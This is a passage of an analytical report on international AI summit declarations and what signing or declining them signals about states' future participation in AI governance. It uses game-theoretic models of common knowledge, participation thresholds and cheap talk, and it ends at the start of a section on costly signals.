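# Signing and refusing to sign AI summit declarations: what it tells states about who will join AI governance

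## The AI summits and what signing a declaration means

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence with AI companies, researchers and civil society groups. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more followed by the end of February 2026. Each produced a declaration or statement for governments to sign. These texts create no legal duties, but dozens of governments have signed them and a few have publicly declined, most prominently the United States and the United Kingdom in Paris in February 2025.

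*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, called the summit series "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance". The series has few institutions behind it, with no charter or fixed membership, and its subject has changed with the host. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo written shortly before the Paris meeting, described "an improvised sequence of summits" that relied heavily on each host country.

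| Date | Place and host | Main text | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | Safety risks from "frontier" AI, the most capable models |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, Republic of Korea, with the UK as co-chair | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Access to AI, sustainability and work, with safety as one theme among several |
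| February 2026 | New Delhi, India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Spreading AI's benefits through access, skills and growth |

A government that signed the first and last of these declarations has agreed to two quite different things. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The New Delhi declaration, on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has one short passage on security, which mentions "industry-led voluntary measures".

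On 9 November 2026, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a text outside the numbered series that returns to the risks of frontier models. The Turkish news agency Anadolu reported in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) that the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, along with executives of ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and four civil society organisations.

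### Why a declaration binds no one in law

A political declaration is a statement that governments agree on without creating any legal duty. The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, is trying to define the wider class of "non-legally binding international agreements". In May 2026 its drafting committee settled on three elements, which the committee's chair, Rolf Einar Fife, set out in *Non-legally binding international agreements* (2026). Such an agreement is in writing, has states, international organisations or both as participants, and "as such" creates no rights or obligations and has no other binding effect under international law.

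The committee's wording, which is still in draft, is meant to distinguish these texts from treaties. It calls states "participants" rather than "parties", and says they "adopt" a text rather than "conclude" it. The committee included the words "as such" because a non-binding text can still have consequences. Lawyers may cite one as evidence of how states understand an existing treaty, Fife noted, and it may have binding effects within a participant's own legal system.

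The summit texts fit the definition fairly well. In *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), officials at the Council of the European Union processed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", a category for which the EU institutions have had standing arrangements since 2017. Fortune also called the New Delhi text nonbinding in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The Paris Call fits less well, because companies signed it alongside governments and the commission has left private entities out of its project.

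How much a signer promises also varies. In the Bletchley text, governments "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks. A government that stopped cooperating on those risks would clearly break that promise, though no court could enforce it. Signers of the Paris Call "commit today to establishing a structured framework for cooperation". The New Delhi text mostly "recognizes" problems and "takes note of" initiatives, nearly all of which it labels voluntary, so it is hard to see how a government could break it.

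### Signing and ratifying a treaty

Unlike signing a summit declaration, signing a treaty creates a legal duty. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that governs how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must "refrain from acts which would defeat the object and purpose" of the treaty (quoted in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

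This obligation is interim and fairly weak. The state does not have to do what the treaty requires until it is bound by it, which normally requires ratification. To ratify, a state completes whatever approval its own constitution demands and then exchanges or deposits a formal instrument. Under the Vienna Convention, that instrument establishes the state's consent "to be bound by a treaty" (copy kept by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, AALCO).

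The Council of Europe (2026), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding international treaty in its field. The Dutch Treaty Database's page on the convention lists 21 signatures, the earliest from 5 September 2024, and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. So even with a treaty, signatories can go a long time without ratifying, the step that gives their signatures full force.

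According to that register, Canada and Japan signed the convention on 11 February 2025, the second day of the Paris summit. Both are also listed under the Paris statement, so within about a day they signed one text with legal consequences and one without. The United States and the United Kingdom had both signed the convention five months before they declined the Paris statement, so a fixed rule against signing international texts on AI cannot explain their refusal.

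### What "signing" usually means at a summit

Countries often don't sign these declarations, although news reports and governments say they do. The Bletchley Declaration has no signature block and ends with a list of countries under the words "The countries represented were". The list doesn't distinguish between attending the summit and agreeing to the declaration, but the UK government wrote in its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) that the countries attending "agreed to" the text.

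The Seoul texts name the participating governments in their opening sentences. The UK government, in *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), called the main text "agreed by world leaders represented" at the summit, while Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), said that ten countries and the European Union "signed" the same declaration. The Paris list is headed "Signatory countries" in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). The New Delhi list is headed "Endorsing countries/international organizations". An earlier draft of the New Delhi declaration, which the Council of the European Union circulated as *AI Impact Summit Declaration 2026*, had the same list with A, B and C in place of names.

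In practice, then, a signatory is a state or company on the list, whether or not anyone held a pen. The decision to go on the list may come well before the summit, and the EU's route onto the Paris list shows how bureaucratic it can be:

- On 19 November 2024 the European Commission told the member states that it intended to endorse the summit's statements, and on 2 December they authorised it to negotiate.
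- National officials discussed drafts at three meetings in January 2025, and the Commission submitted the final text on 4 February.
- The next day the Council of the European Union, in *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put the question to the member states and told them to answer yes or no by email.
- They all voted in favour, and the vote closed on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

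The summit opened four days later. On 7 February, the Council of the European Union circulated a near-final text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which still had "XX" in place of the number of participating countries. A footnote in that version limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits.

The lists of signatories can also grow after a summit ends. The Indian news agency IANS, in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), reported three additions within days of the summit: Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala. Copies of the Paris list differ too. Canada's has 60 names, while Climate Action, a sustainability news outlet, counted 63, perhaps because some governments joined late.

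### Ways for a name to be missing or qualified

Some governments are missing from a declaration because they never had the choice to sign, so a missing name is not necessarily a refusal. Kenya is not among the leaders in the Seoul Declaration of 21 May 2024. The leaders' group was small, and Kenya was most likely not invited to join it. Kenya evidently had no objection to the summit's aims, since it supported the ministers' longer statement the next day.

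Mexico was absent from Bletchley, since it is not on the list of governments represented there. The list does not show whether Britain had invited it. The later texts do not always show who attended. Brazil, China and Ireland were all at Bletchley but appear in neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement from Seoul. A reader with only these lists could not tell whether the three governments missed the Seoul meeting or attended and declined to sign.

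Refusal is the narrower case in which an invited state decides not to sign. The clearest example is the Paris summit, where US Vice President JD Vance spoke but his government did not sign the statement. The British government, for its own reasons, did not sign either, as The Brussels Times reported in *Paris Summit* (2025).

A state can also change its position by joining later. New Zealand was not at Bletchley, but it "joined the commitment" to the declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit, according to a note the UK government added under the original list. Its earlier absence from the list did not mean that it disapproved.

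A government can also sign a declaration and publicly disown its purpose, as the United States did in New Delhi. The head of its delegation told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and warned other countries against "purely symbolic" international efforts (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). Brookings, in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, considered the endorsement noteworthy because the United States had not signed the Paris statement. Endorsing the New Delhi text and rejecting global governance are not strictly contradictory, since the text proposes no global regulator and refers to "respecting national sovereignty". Washington could accept the wording while rejecting what some others at the summit hoped it would lead to.

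A state can also qualify its support much less visibly. When Italy voted for the EU to endorse the Paris statement, it attached a note reserving the right to decide later whether to join a platform for public-interest AI, one of the initiatives in the statement, because there were "not enough details" about it. The Council of the European Union recorded the note, but Italy's name appears on the Paris list with no mark beside it.

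### Participation signals

A participation signal is a public act that others use to infer whether a state will take part in a joint effort, such as a network of institutes that test AI models, a common system for reporting accidents, or eventually a treaty. Signing or not signing a summit declaration could be such a signal.

The United States declined to sign in Paris but endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, under the same administration. A government that had concluded from Paris that Washington would stay out of joint texts on AI would have been wrong. It would also have been hard to read the New Delhi endorsement as acceptance of global governance, because Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said the administration still held the opposing view it had stated "many times".

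When a government signs or refuses to sign a declaration, it can change what other governments expect it to do, and what they expect each other to expect. The second effect matters because many joint efforts are only worth joining if enough others join. Suppose Norway is deciding whether to send reports of serious AI accidents to a shared international register. The register is of little use if only Norway files reports, so Norway has to guess what Canada and Japan will do, while they are guessing about Norway. A private promise from Canada would help Norway with its own guess, but Japan wouldn't know about it. If Canada makes the promise on a public list, Norway can also assume that Japan has seen it, and that Japan assumes the same of Norway. In this way a public list might produce common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

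## Theory: how a public signature can change what states expect of each other

Norway, Canada and Japan could all favour a shared accident register, and each know that the other two favour it, yet never set one up. Norway might suspect that Canada is unsure of Japan's support and will therefore probably hold back. Norway would then hold back itself, even though Canada has no such doubt.

The three governments have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) calls mutual knowledge, which means only that each knows the fact. In the entry's example, students all arrive for a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, nobody learns anything about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. They all now know that the others know, and that the others know that they know.

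A puzzle in the same entry shows how announcing something that everyone already knows can change what people do. Two of the guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, then rings a bell repeatedly until every messy guest has wiped their face. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy guest then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce on anyone and wiped their face at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second. Both knew before the announcement that somebody was messy, but neither knew that the other knew it, and without that they could not have worked out that their own faces were messy.

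Summit texts often repeat what governments already believe. Probably none of the governments that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration learned anything new from its warning about frontier AI. Such a text can still affect what governments do if each cares what the others know.

### How an event becomes common knowledge

Taken literally, common knowledge requires an endless chain of "she knows that he knows that she knows", and no foreign ministry reasons like that. The philosopher David Lewis dealt with this problem in *Convention* (1969), a book about conventions such as those of language. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs, the whole chain follows from a public event that meets a few conditions:

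- Everyone knows that the event happened.
- Anyone who knows that it happened also knows that everyone else knows.
- Everyone can draw a certain conclusion from it.
- People know that they share standards of reasoning and background information, so each can assume that the others drew the same conclusion.

Publishing a list of signatories could be an event of this kind. Norway reads the list, knows that Japan has read it, and concludes that Canada means to take part. Norway can then assume that Japan concluded the same. The last condition is the most doubtful for governments, which often have different background information and may interpret the same list differently.

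Lewis was describing good reasons to believe something, and such a belief can still be wrong. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because there is "no assurance that it will be knowledge". Governments can therefore have common knowledge, in Lewis's sense, that Canada will take part, and Canada can still stay out. Whether anyone should believe a signature in the first place depends on what a government gives up by signing.

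In *Agreeing to Disagree*, the economist Robert Aumann (1976) defined common knowledge mathematically. He then proved that if two people start with the same beliefs and receive different evidence about an event, their updated estimates of its probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge between them. Two governments might state openly, year after year, that they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. If they mean what they say and reason as the theorem assumes, they must have started from different beliefs, and exchanging estimates at another summit may not bring them any closer.

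### Chwe's argument about ceremonies

In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Suk-Young Chwe (2001) used common knowledge to explain why societies hold ceremonies. He considered coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in something only if others do. A message saying "let's all take part" is not enough to solve such a problem, because each person also has to know that the others received it. A ceremony whose participants see each other taking part can provide that knowledge.

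One of Chwe's examples is the royal progress, a monarch's ceremonial journey through the country. Chwe pointed out that the usual explanation of its power, which is its symbolism (such as the townsmen dressed as virtues in the progress of Elizabeth I), leaves out the crowds. Each onlooker saw the queen, saw that everyone else was looking at her, and knew that people further along the route would see the same thing. If people are more willing to obey a ruler whom others obey, the size of the audience matters in itself.

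The same words can therefore have different effects depending on how people receive them. In 1996, callers working for Bob Dole's presidential campaign phoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan. A spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Chwe objected that a voter who got a call had little idea whether anyone else had received one, whereas people watching a commercial know that others are watching it too.

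*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* provides some experimental support for this. Participants could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a potentially higher one, which they received only if the partner made the same choice. More of them tried to work together when a loudspeaker broadcast the payoffs than when a messenger told both partners or when each found out separately. This suggests that people treat common knowledge differently from facts they merely share. However, the participants were individuals, not governments, so the result doesn't show how large any effect would be at a summit.

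Even if people can't follow more than a few layers of "I know that you know", they can recognise common knowledge from experience. Two people who make eye contact don't need to reason through the layers, and diplomats in a plenary hall presumably don't either. The strict definition requires every layer. Chwe discussed an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein in which two people have ninety-nine layers and still can't coordinate because they lack the hundredth. Less demanding versions require only that each person believes with, say, 90 percent probability that the other believes it, and so on.

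### How well a summit fits

The group photograph is the part of a summit that looks most like a ritual. Chwe stressed the importance of participants being able to see each other, citing the circular council chamber in Fort Worth, Texas, whose architect wanted the audience to see one another as well as the council. Leaders in a group photograph face the camera, but they know who else was standing there. But the photograph makes only attendance common knowledge. JD Vance, for example, spoke at the Paris summit, although his government did not sign the statement.

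A published list is much better evidence of agreement. Chwe compared public and private messages to emails sent with "cc", which shows every recipient who else received the message, and "bcc", which hides the names. A list of signatories works like the "cc" line. An open list can keep growing, but late names add less common knowledge than those on the list when governments were paying attention. Probably few governments noticed New Zealand's late addition to the Bletchley list, and fewer still would have counted on others noticing.

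A shared text helps because every government can look up exactly what the others agreed to. Chwe made a similar point about the fixed wording of rituals, which lets someone whose attention has drifted know what everyone else heard. Still, governments can all know the wording without knowing how the others understand it. The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, for example, but a government that saw the text as a step towards joint rules could not assume that Washington saw it that way, since the head of the American delegation had rejected global governance in front of the whole summit.

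Vague wording makes this worse. In *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows* (2025), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that blunt statements generate common knowledge and polite euphemisms do not. When governments "take note of" an initiative, each has to guess what the others meant.

The AI summits do rather poorly at creating common knowledge through repetition. Chwe used the example of Leipzig, in East Germany, to show that precedent can produce common knowledge without an announcement. From 1982, a church there held peace prayers every Monday from five to six in the afternoon. The demonstrations that followed drew fewer than a thousand people for years, but everyone knew when and where they happened, and in October 1989 as many as 325,000 people turned up without anyone having to organise it. The AI summits also recur, so a government that has attended all of them leads others to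 expect it at the next one. It's harder to say what its repeated signing leads them to expect, because the subject of the declaration has changed with the host.

### Why private assurances do less

Private assurances between governments can be more candid and specific than anything in a declaration, but they are a slow way to produce common knowledge. One public announcement replaces the many rounds of private conversation it would otherwise take. Suppose six governments, including Norway, Canada and Japan, talk privately in all fifteen possible pairs. Each then knows what the other five have promised it, but Norway still doesn't know what Canada told Japan, or whether Japan believed it. Norway needs a second round of conversations to find out, and then Japan doesn't know what Norway has learned.

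*Common Knowledge on Networks* (2015) describes two ways for members of a group to share their willingness to take part. They can gather and declare it face to face, or they can inform each other separately as a workable shortcut. The shortcut may be good enough in a small group whose members talk constantly. Chwe observed that people whose friends know each other tend to coordinate well, because each is more likely to know what the others know. The member states of the European Union are in roughly that position, so a summit adds less to what they know about each other than to what Kenya and Japan know about each other.

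Private assurances are also enough when one side doesn't need persuading. If Canada will join the register whatever happens, Norway only has to know that, and Canada doesn't have to know that Norway knows.

The same difference between public and private applies to bad news. In 1977, the Egyptian president Anwar el-Sadat tried to raise the price of bread and set off major riots. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller instead. Chwe wrote that each customer could notice the smaller loaf but could not be sure how many others had noticed. A state that quietly stays off a list is a bit like the smaller loaf. When a state declines in public, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, every other government can take its absence into account and expect the rest to do the same.

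### Threshold models

Threshold models specify how many others, or which ones, a state is waiting for. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group that the person would have to see join first. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. A state's participation threshold is the equivalent for joining a joint effort.

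Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the second person, and those two bring in the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 were replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow. The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe one as radicals and the other as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

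In general, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r(t) the share already rioting at time t. The share at the next step is r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Small changes in the thresholds can greatly change the result. Granovetter found that when thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six as the standard deviation increases, then jumps to nearly 100 when it passes roughly 12.2. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter's article with moving attention from people's average interest in acting together to how that interest is distributed.

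States differ in size as well as in willingness to join. Suppose six states are deciding whether to join an accident register. Each has a weight reflecting how much it would add to the register, and the weights sum to 100. Each state joins once the combined weight of the states already in the register reaches its threshold.

| State | Weight | Threshold | Weight in after it joins | Final weight if it refuses |
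| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| R | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Q | 10 | 15 | 25 | 15 |
| P | 10 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| M | 25 | 35 | 60 | 35 |
| L | 40 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

If nobody refuses, all six join. If L refuses, the other five still join, and participation is 60. If M refuses, participation is 35, because L won't join without M. If P refuses, participation is 25, because it never reaches the 35 that M needs or the 60 that L needs. P has a quarter of L's weight, but its refusal lowers participation far more, so the effect of a refusal depends on the state's place in the order as well as its size.

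A large state's refusal can still do harm. L comes last in this example, but if L were the state willing to go first and the others were all waiting for it, its refusal would leave nobody in. To judge how much a refusal matters, an observer would need to know who is waiting for whom, which a list of signatories doesn't show. A final participation of 25 would also be poor evidence that M and L disliked the register, since both would have joined if P had.

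The example is fragile because every state joins at exactly its threshold. If M needed only 25 and L only 50, P could refuse and everyone else would still join, for a total of 90. A coalition can survive a refusal when participation exceeds the remaining states' thresholds by enough to cover the loss.

### When both outcomes confirm themselves

If S's threshold rises from 0 to 5, no state is willing to go first. Whether they all join or all stay out then depends on which they expect the others to do, and either expectation proves correct. Even L's threshold is met if the others join, since the other five have a combined weight of 60. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the possibility of several stable outcomes as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling's work on such models.

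Which outcome the six states reach depends on what they expect of each other, not on their preferences. A public event can settle those expectations, even if it involves only some of the states. S will join if states with a combined weight of at least 5 join too, and R has a weight of 10. R also needs 5 from others, and S has a weight of 5. If these two states, the smallest of the six, announce at a summit that they will join, and each believes the other, the combined weight of the states joining reaches 15 and the remaining four follow in turn. A conspicuous refusal could instead lead states to expect that others will stay out.

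A private message from R to S might fail here. Suppose R tells S that it will join if it can count on S to join. S may believe this and still wonder whether R is sure enough of S to join. A far-sighted S could go first and trust R to follow, but it would need to know R's threshold. The basic threshold model leaves out such foresight, because its states respond only to the combined weight of those that have already joined.

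### When governments rely too much on a public signal

A public event could move everyone in the wrong direction as well as the right one. In *Social Value of Public Information*, the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) worked out how much weight people give to public information when they care about each other's choices. In their model, each person wants to do what suits the facts and also what others are doing. Nobody knows the facts exactly, but everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one.

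Let a be the precision of the public signal and b the precision of the private signal, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the wish to match others. The weight that each person puts on the public signal is then

a / (a + b(1 − r)).

When a = b = 1 and there is no wish to match others, the weight is 0.5, as it should be for two equally good sources. It rises to 0.8 when r = 0.75.

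The reason is that the public signal is a better guide to other people's estimates than to the facts. A person's estimate of the facts gives equal weight to the public signal and a private signal. To guess the average estimate of the others, that person also has to guess their private signals, which they can't see, and the best guess at those is again half public signal. The public signal therefore gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Its weight is 0.875 in a guess about what others guess, and it approaches 1 as more layers of guessing are added.

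Suppose that several governments are deciding how many staff to assign to a joint programme for testing AI models, and that the right number is 20 each. Their private reports average 20, but an unusually warm summit has left the public impression that the right number is 40. If the governments didn't care about matching each other, they would assign 30 on average. Because they do, with r = 0.75, they assign 36. If a gloomy summit had left the impression that the right number was zero, they would assign 4 with the wish to match and 10 without it. Each government knows that the public impression is no more reliable than its own reports, but gives it more weight because it expects the others to do the same.

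In *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, Angeletos and Pavan (2007) found the same sensitivity to public information in a wider class of models and showed that it makes the total outcome more volatile.

Morris and Shin also showed that more precise public information can make people worse off, though this needs fairly extreme conditions. With r = 0.75, their formula implies that a public signal leaves people worse off than no signal only if it is less than half as precise as each person's private information. Improving the signal slightly makes them worse off only if private information is more than eight times as precise, and other values of r make this second condition harder to meet. Svensson (2005), in *Social Value of Public Information*, replied that their paper "Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con". In the staffing example, where the two signals are equally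 precise, the governments are better off on average with the summit than without it, even though they sometimes make the same mistake together.

The welfare result also rests on an assumption that doesn't fit AI governance well. In the model, matching others is a contest in which one person's gain is another's loss, so coordination has no value to the group. But an accident register is more useful when more states report to it. The formula for the weight doesn't depend on how society values coordination, so the danger of a shared mistake remains. The case against public signals is still weaker here than in the model.

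### What the models assume

The six-state example treats every threshold as known. Granovetter's model also assumes complete information, though he acknowledged that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. David Dozier tested the model using records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. He estimated thresholds from 18 villages and predicted the outcomes in the other five. The threshold model did much better than standard methods when background characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. This exercise would be hard to repeat for AI summits because there are far fewer governments than villagers, and a government has good reasons to hide its threshold, for instance to get a concession for joining.

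The models also assume a single joint project. A summit declaration usually covers several, and a signature doesn't show which one the state has in mind. A state can be eager to share accident reports while refusing to let foreign institutes test its companies' models, so it would have a different threshold for each project. Its weight would probably differ too. A country with no frontier AI companies adds little to a testing network but could add a lot to an accident register.

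Finally, the models assume that states want to join if others do. Granovetter noted that this can fail at high levels of participation. A diner might avoid a packed restaurant as well as an empty one. A government might likewise want to join a small group in which it would have influence, but lose interest once the group is large. Some governments may not care what others do, so a list of signatories would not affect their decisions.

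The more serious problem is free riding. If other countries pay for AI safety research and publish the results, a state may prefer to read them without contributing. Chwe distinguished this sharply from a coordination problem, because common knowledge that everyone else will contribute gives a free rider no reason to do the same. It could even encourage a state to stay out. Penalties might change that, but governments would have to coordinate on imposing them, since few would want to do so alone.

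In Morris and Shin's model, people who want to do the opposite of what others do rely less on public information than its precision warrants. If public and private signals are equally precise and the wish to differ has a strength of 0.75, the public signal gets about 0.36 of the total weight, compared with 0.8 when people want to match each other.

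## Theory: what a signature or a refusal reveals when signing costs little

A published list can make it common knowledge that Canada has signed a declaration without giving anyone a reason to think Canada will act on it. A government that has no intention of sharing accident reports can sign a text in favour of sharing them and gain some goodwill. If such governments sign as readily as sincere ones, other states can learn very little from the list about who will take part in a joint project.

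### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't verify it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) argued that such statements can still be informative. A speaker has a reason to be honest when a listener who believes a lie might do something that hurts the speaker too.

Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. The employer has a demanding job and an easy one. If Sally would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding one when it is low, the employer can simply ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer learns nothing. She can make the claim just as easily in both cases, but it is believable only in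 the first, where she wants the employer to think she has high ability if and only if she does. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-signalling.

A summit declaration is probably more like the better-paid job. A government might want others to think it is responsible about AI whether or not it plans to do anything. But it may limit how much it exaggerates, because a government known for great enthusiasm could be asked to pay for the project.

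Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can't credibly report an exact figure but may be able to report a rough range. Suppose a government's willingness to cooperate lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and it would like others to overestimate that willingness by 0.1. If it minds missing this target equally in either direction, the most it can convey is whether its willingness is above or below 0.3. Others will then estimate willingness at 0.65 on average for governments that call themselves willing, and at 0.15 for the rest. The cutoff is 0.3 because a government at that point would like others to estimate 0.4, which is midway between 0.15 and 0.65, so it has no preference between the two.

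If the wish to exaggerate grows to 0.2, the dividing line falls to 0.1. Nine governments in ten then call themselves willing, which raises the estimate for each of them only from 0.5 to 0.55. For a government that doesn't, the estimate falls to 0.05. Once the wish to exaggerate reaches 0.25, what governments say no longer changes the estimate.

Signatures can also be uninformative because governments ignore them. A government that expects its signature to be ignored has no reason to sign carefully, so the others are right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin call this babbling. It is always consistent with rational behaviour, but they doubt that people who share a language often behave this way.

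### Aumann's objection

When a government makes a promise, others also have to ask whether the government would still want to keep it if they believed it. If Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to and he believes her, he'll go there, so she'll want to go there too. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. One might expect promises to join a coordination project to work the same way.

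In 1990, Robert Aumann objected that a promise can pass this test and still be no evidence that it will be kept. Suppose Canada and Japan are each deciding whether to share confidential accident reports. The payoffs below are Aumann's, with Canada's listed first.

| | Japan shares | Japan withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada shares | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Canada withholds | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each country does best by matching the other's choice to share or withhold, so this is a coordination problem. But if Canada secretly plans to withhold, it gets 8 when Japan shares and 7 when Japan doesn't, perhaps because it can read Japan's reports. Canada therefore wants Japan to share whether or not Canada will, and would promise to share in either case. Aumann concluded that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do".

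Japan also has to be very confident that Canada will share before sharing is worth the risk. Let p be the probability that Canada shares. Japan's expected payoff is 9p if it shares and 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p, if it withholds. Sharing is better only if 9p is greater than 7 + p, so p must exceed 7/8. If Japan put the chance at 80 percent before Canada's promise and learns nothing from the promise, it will withhold. If Canada reasons the same way about Japan, both get 7 instead of the 9 they could have had.

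The objection depends on how much a country gains when the other cooperates and it does not. If the register let only contributors read the reports, a country that withheld might get 7 whatever the other did. It would then have no reason to lie about its plans, and Japan would need to be only 7/9, or about 78 percent, confident. The rules of a joint project can therefore affect how far governments should believe a promise to join it.

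### How people behave in Aumann's game

Farrell replied to Aumann that it matters when the speaker decides what to do. If Canada has already decided to withhold, its promise is worthless. If it promises first and decides later, expecting Japan to believe the promise, it can get 9 by sharing but only 8 by withholding, so it has a reason to keep its word.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested both positions in an experiment with 252 participants in Barcelona. They played in anonymous pairs that changed every round, and in most versions one member of each pair told the other in a written note which option they intended to choose. In some sessions the sender had to choose before writing the note, and everyone knew this.

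| Version of the game | Pairs in which both cooperated |
| --- | --- |
| No message | 16% |
| Message first, then choice | 86% |
| Choice first, then message | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 2% |

When senders wrote their message before choosing, 94 percent of those who promised to cooperate did so, although Aumann's logic gave their partners no reason to believe them. When senders chose first, the figure was 57 percent and varied widely between groups. In the prisoner's dilemma sessions, where a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, most senders still promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those who promised did so. This rules out the explanation that people simply keep written promises.

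Another experiment gave Aumann's objection more support. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players send messages in a game where cooperating also required 7/8 confidence that the other player would cooperate. According to Charness, messages raised the share of cooperative choices from 19 to 42 percent, but even when both players had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time. In a similar game where a defector gained nothing from the other's cooperation, the figure was 96 percent. Promises still had some effect in Aumann's game, but people trusted them far less.

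Summits look more like the versions in which promises worked less well, because many governments sign at once and often settle their policy before deciding whether to sign. But the players in Barcelona were mostly students who never knew whom they were playing against, while foreign ministries deal with each other for decades and remember broken promises.

### Signing what a state would do anyway

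Even if every signatory kept its word, signing might not have changed what any of them did. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties. Other scholars had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that states mostly choose to make treaties that require only modest departures from what they would have done anyway.

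Downs and colleagues compared this to a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds no increase after rehearsals are cut. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra may have switched to easier music. To judge a treaty's difficulty, Downs and colleagues proposed measuring its "depth of cooperation", or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

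In their model of a tariff treaty, deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so require longer punishments. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

Downs and colleagues found little depth in several famous agreements. SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. States made most of their cuts in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty meant to limit those emissions. Downs and colleagues also doubted that START was as deep as its 40 percent cut in the warheads it covered suggests, because the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up no longer existed.

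The criticism that signing doesn't change conduct applies even more to a non-binding declaration than to a treaty. But a signature that changes nothing can still be informative. If governments only signed texts that matched their existing plans, a list of signatories would be a good guide to those plans. The list is a less useful guide for some summit declarations, such as New Delhi's, because they are so easy to accept that governments with very different plans can all sign them.

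### Costly signals

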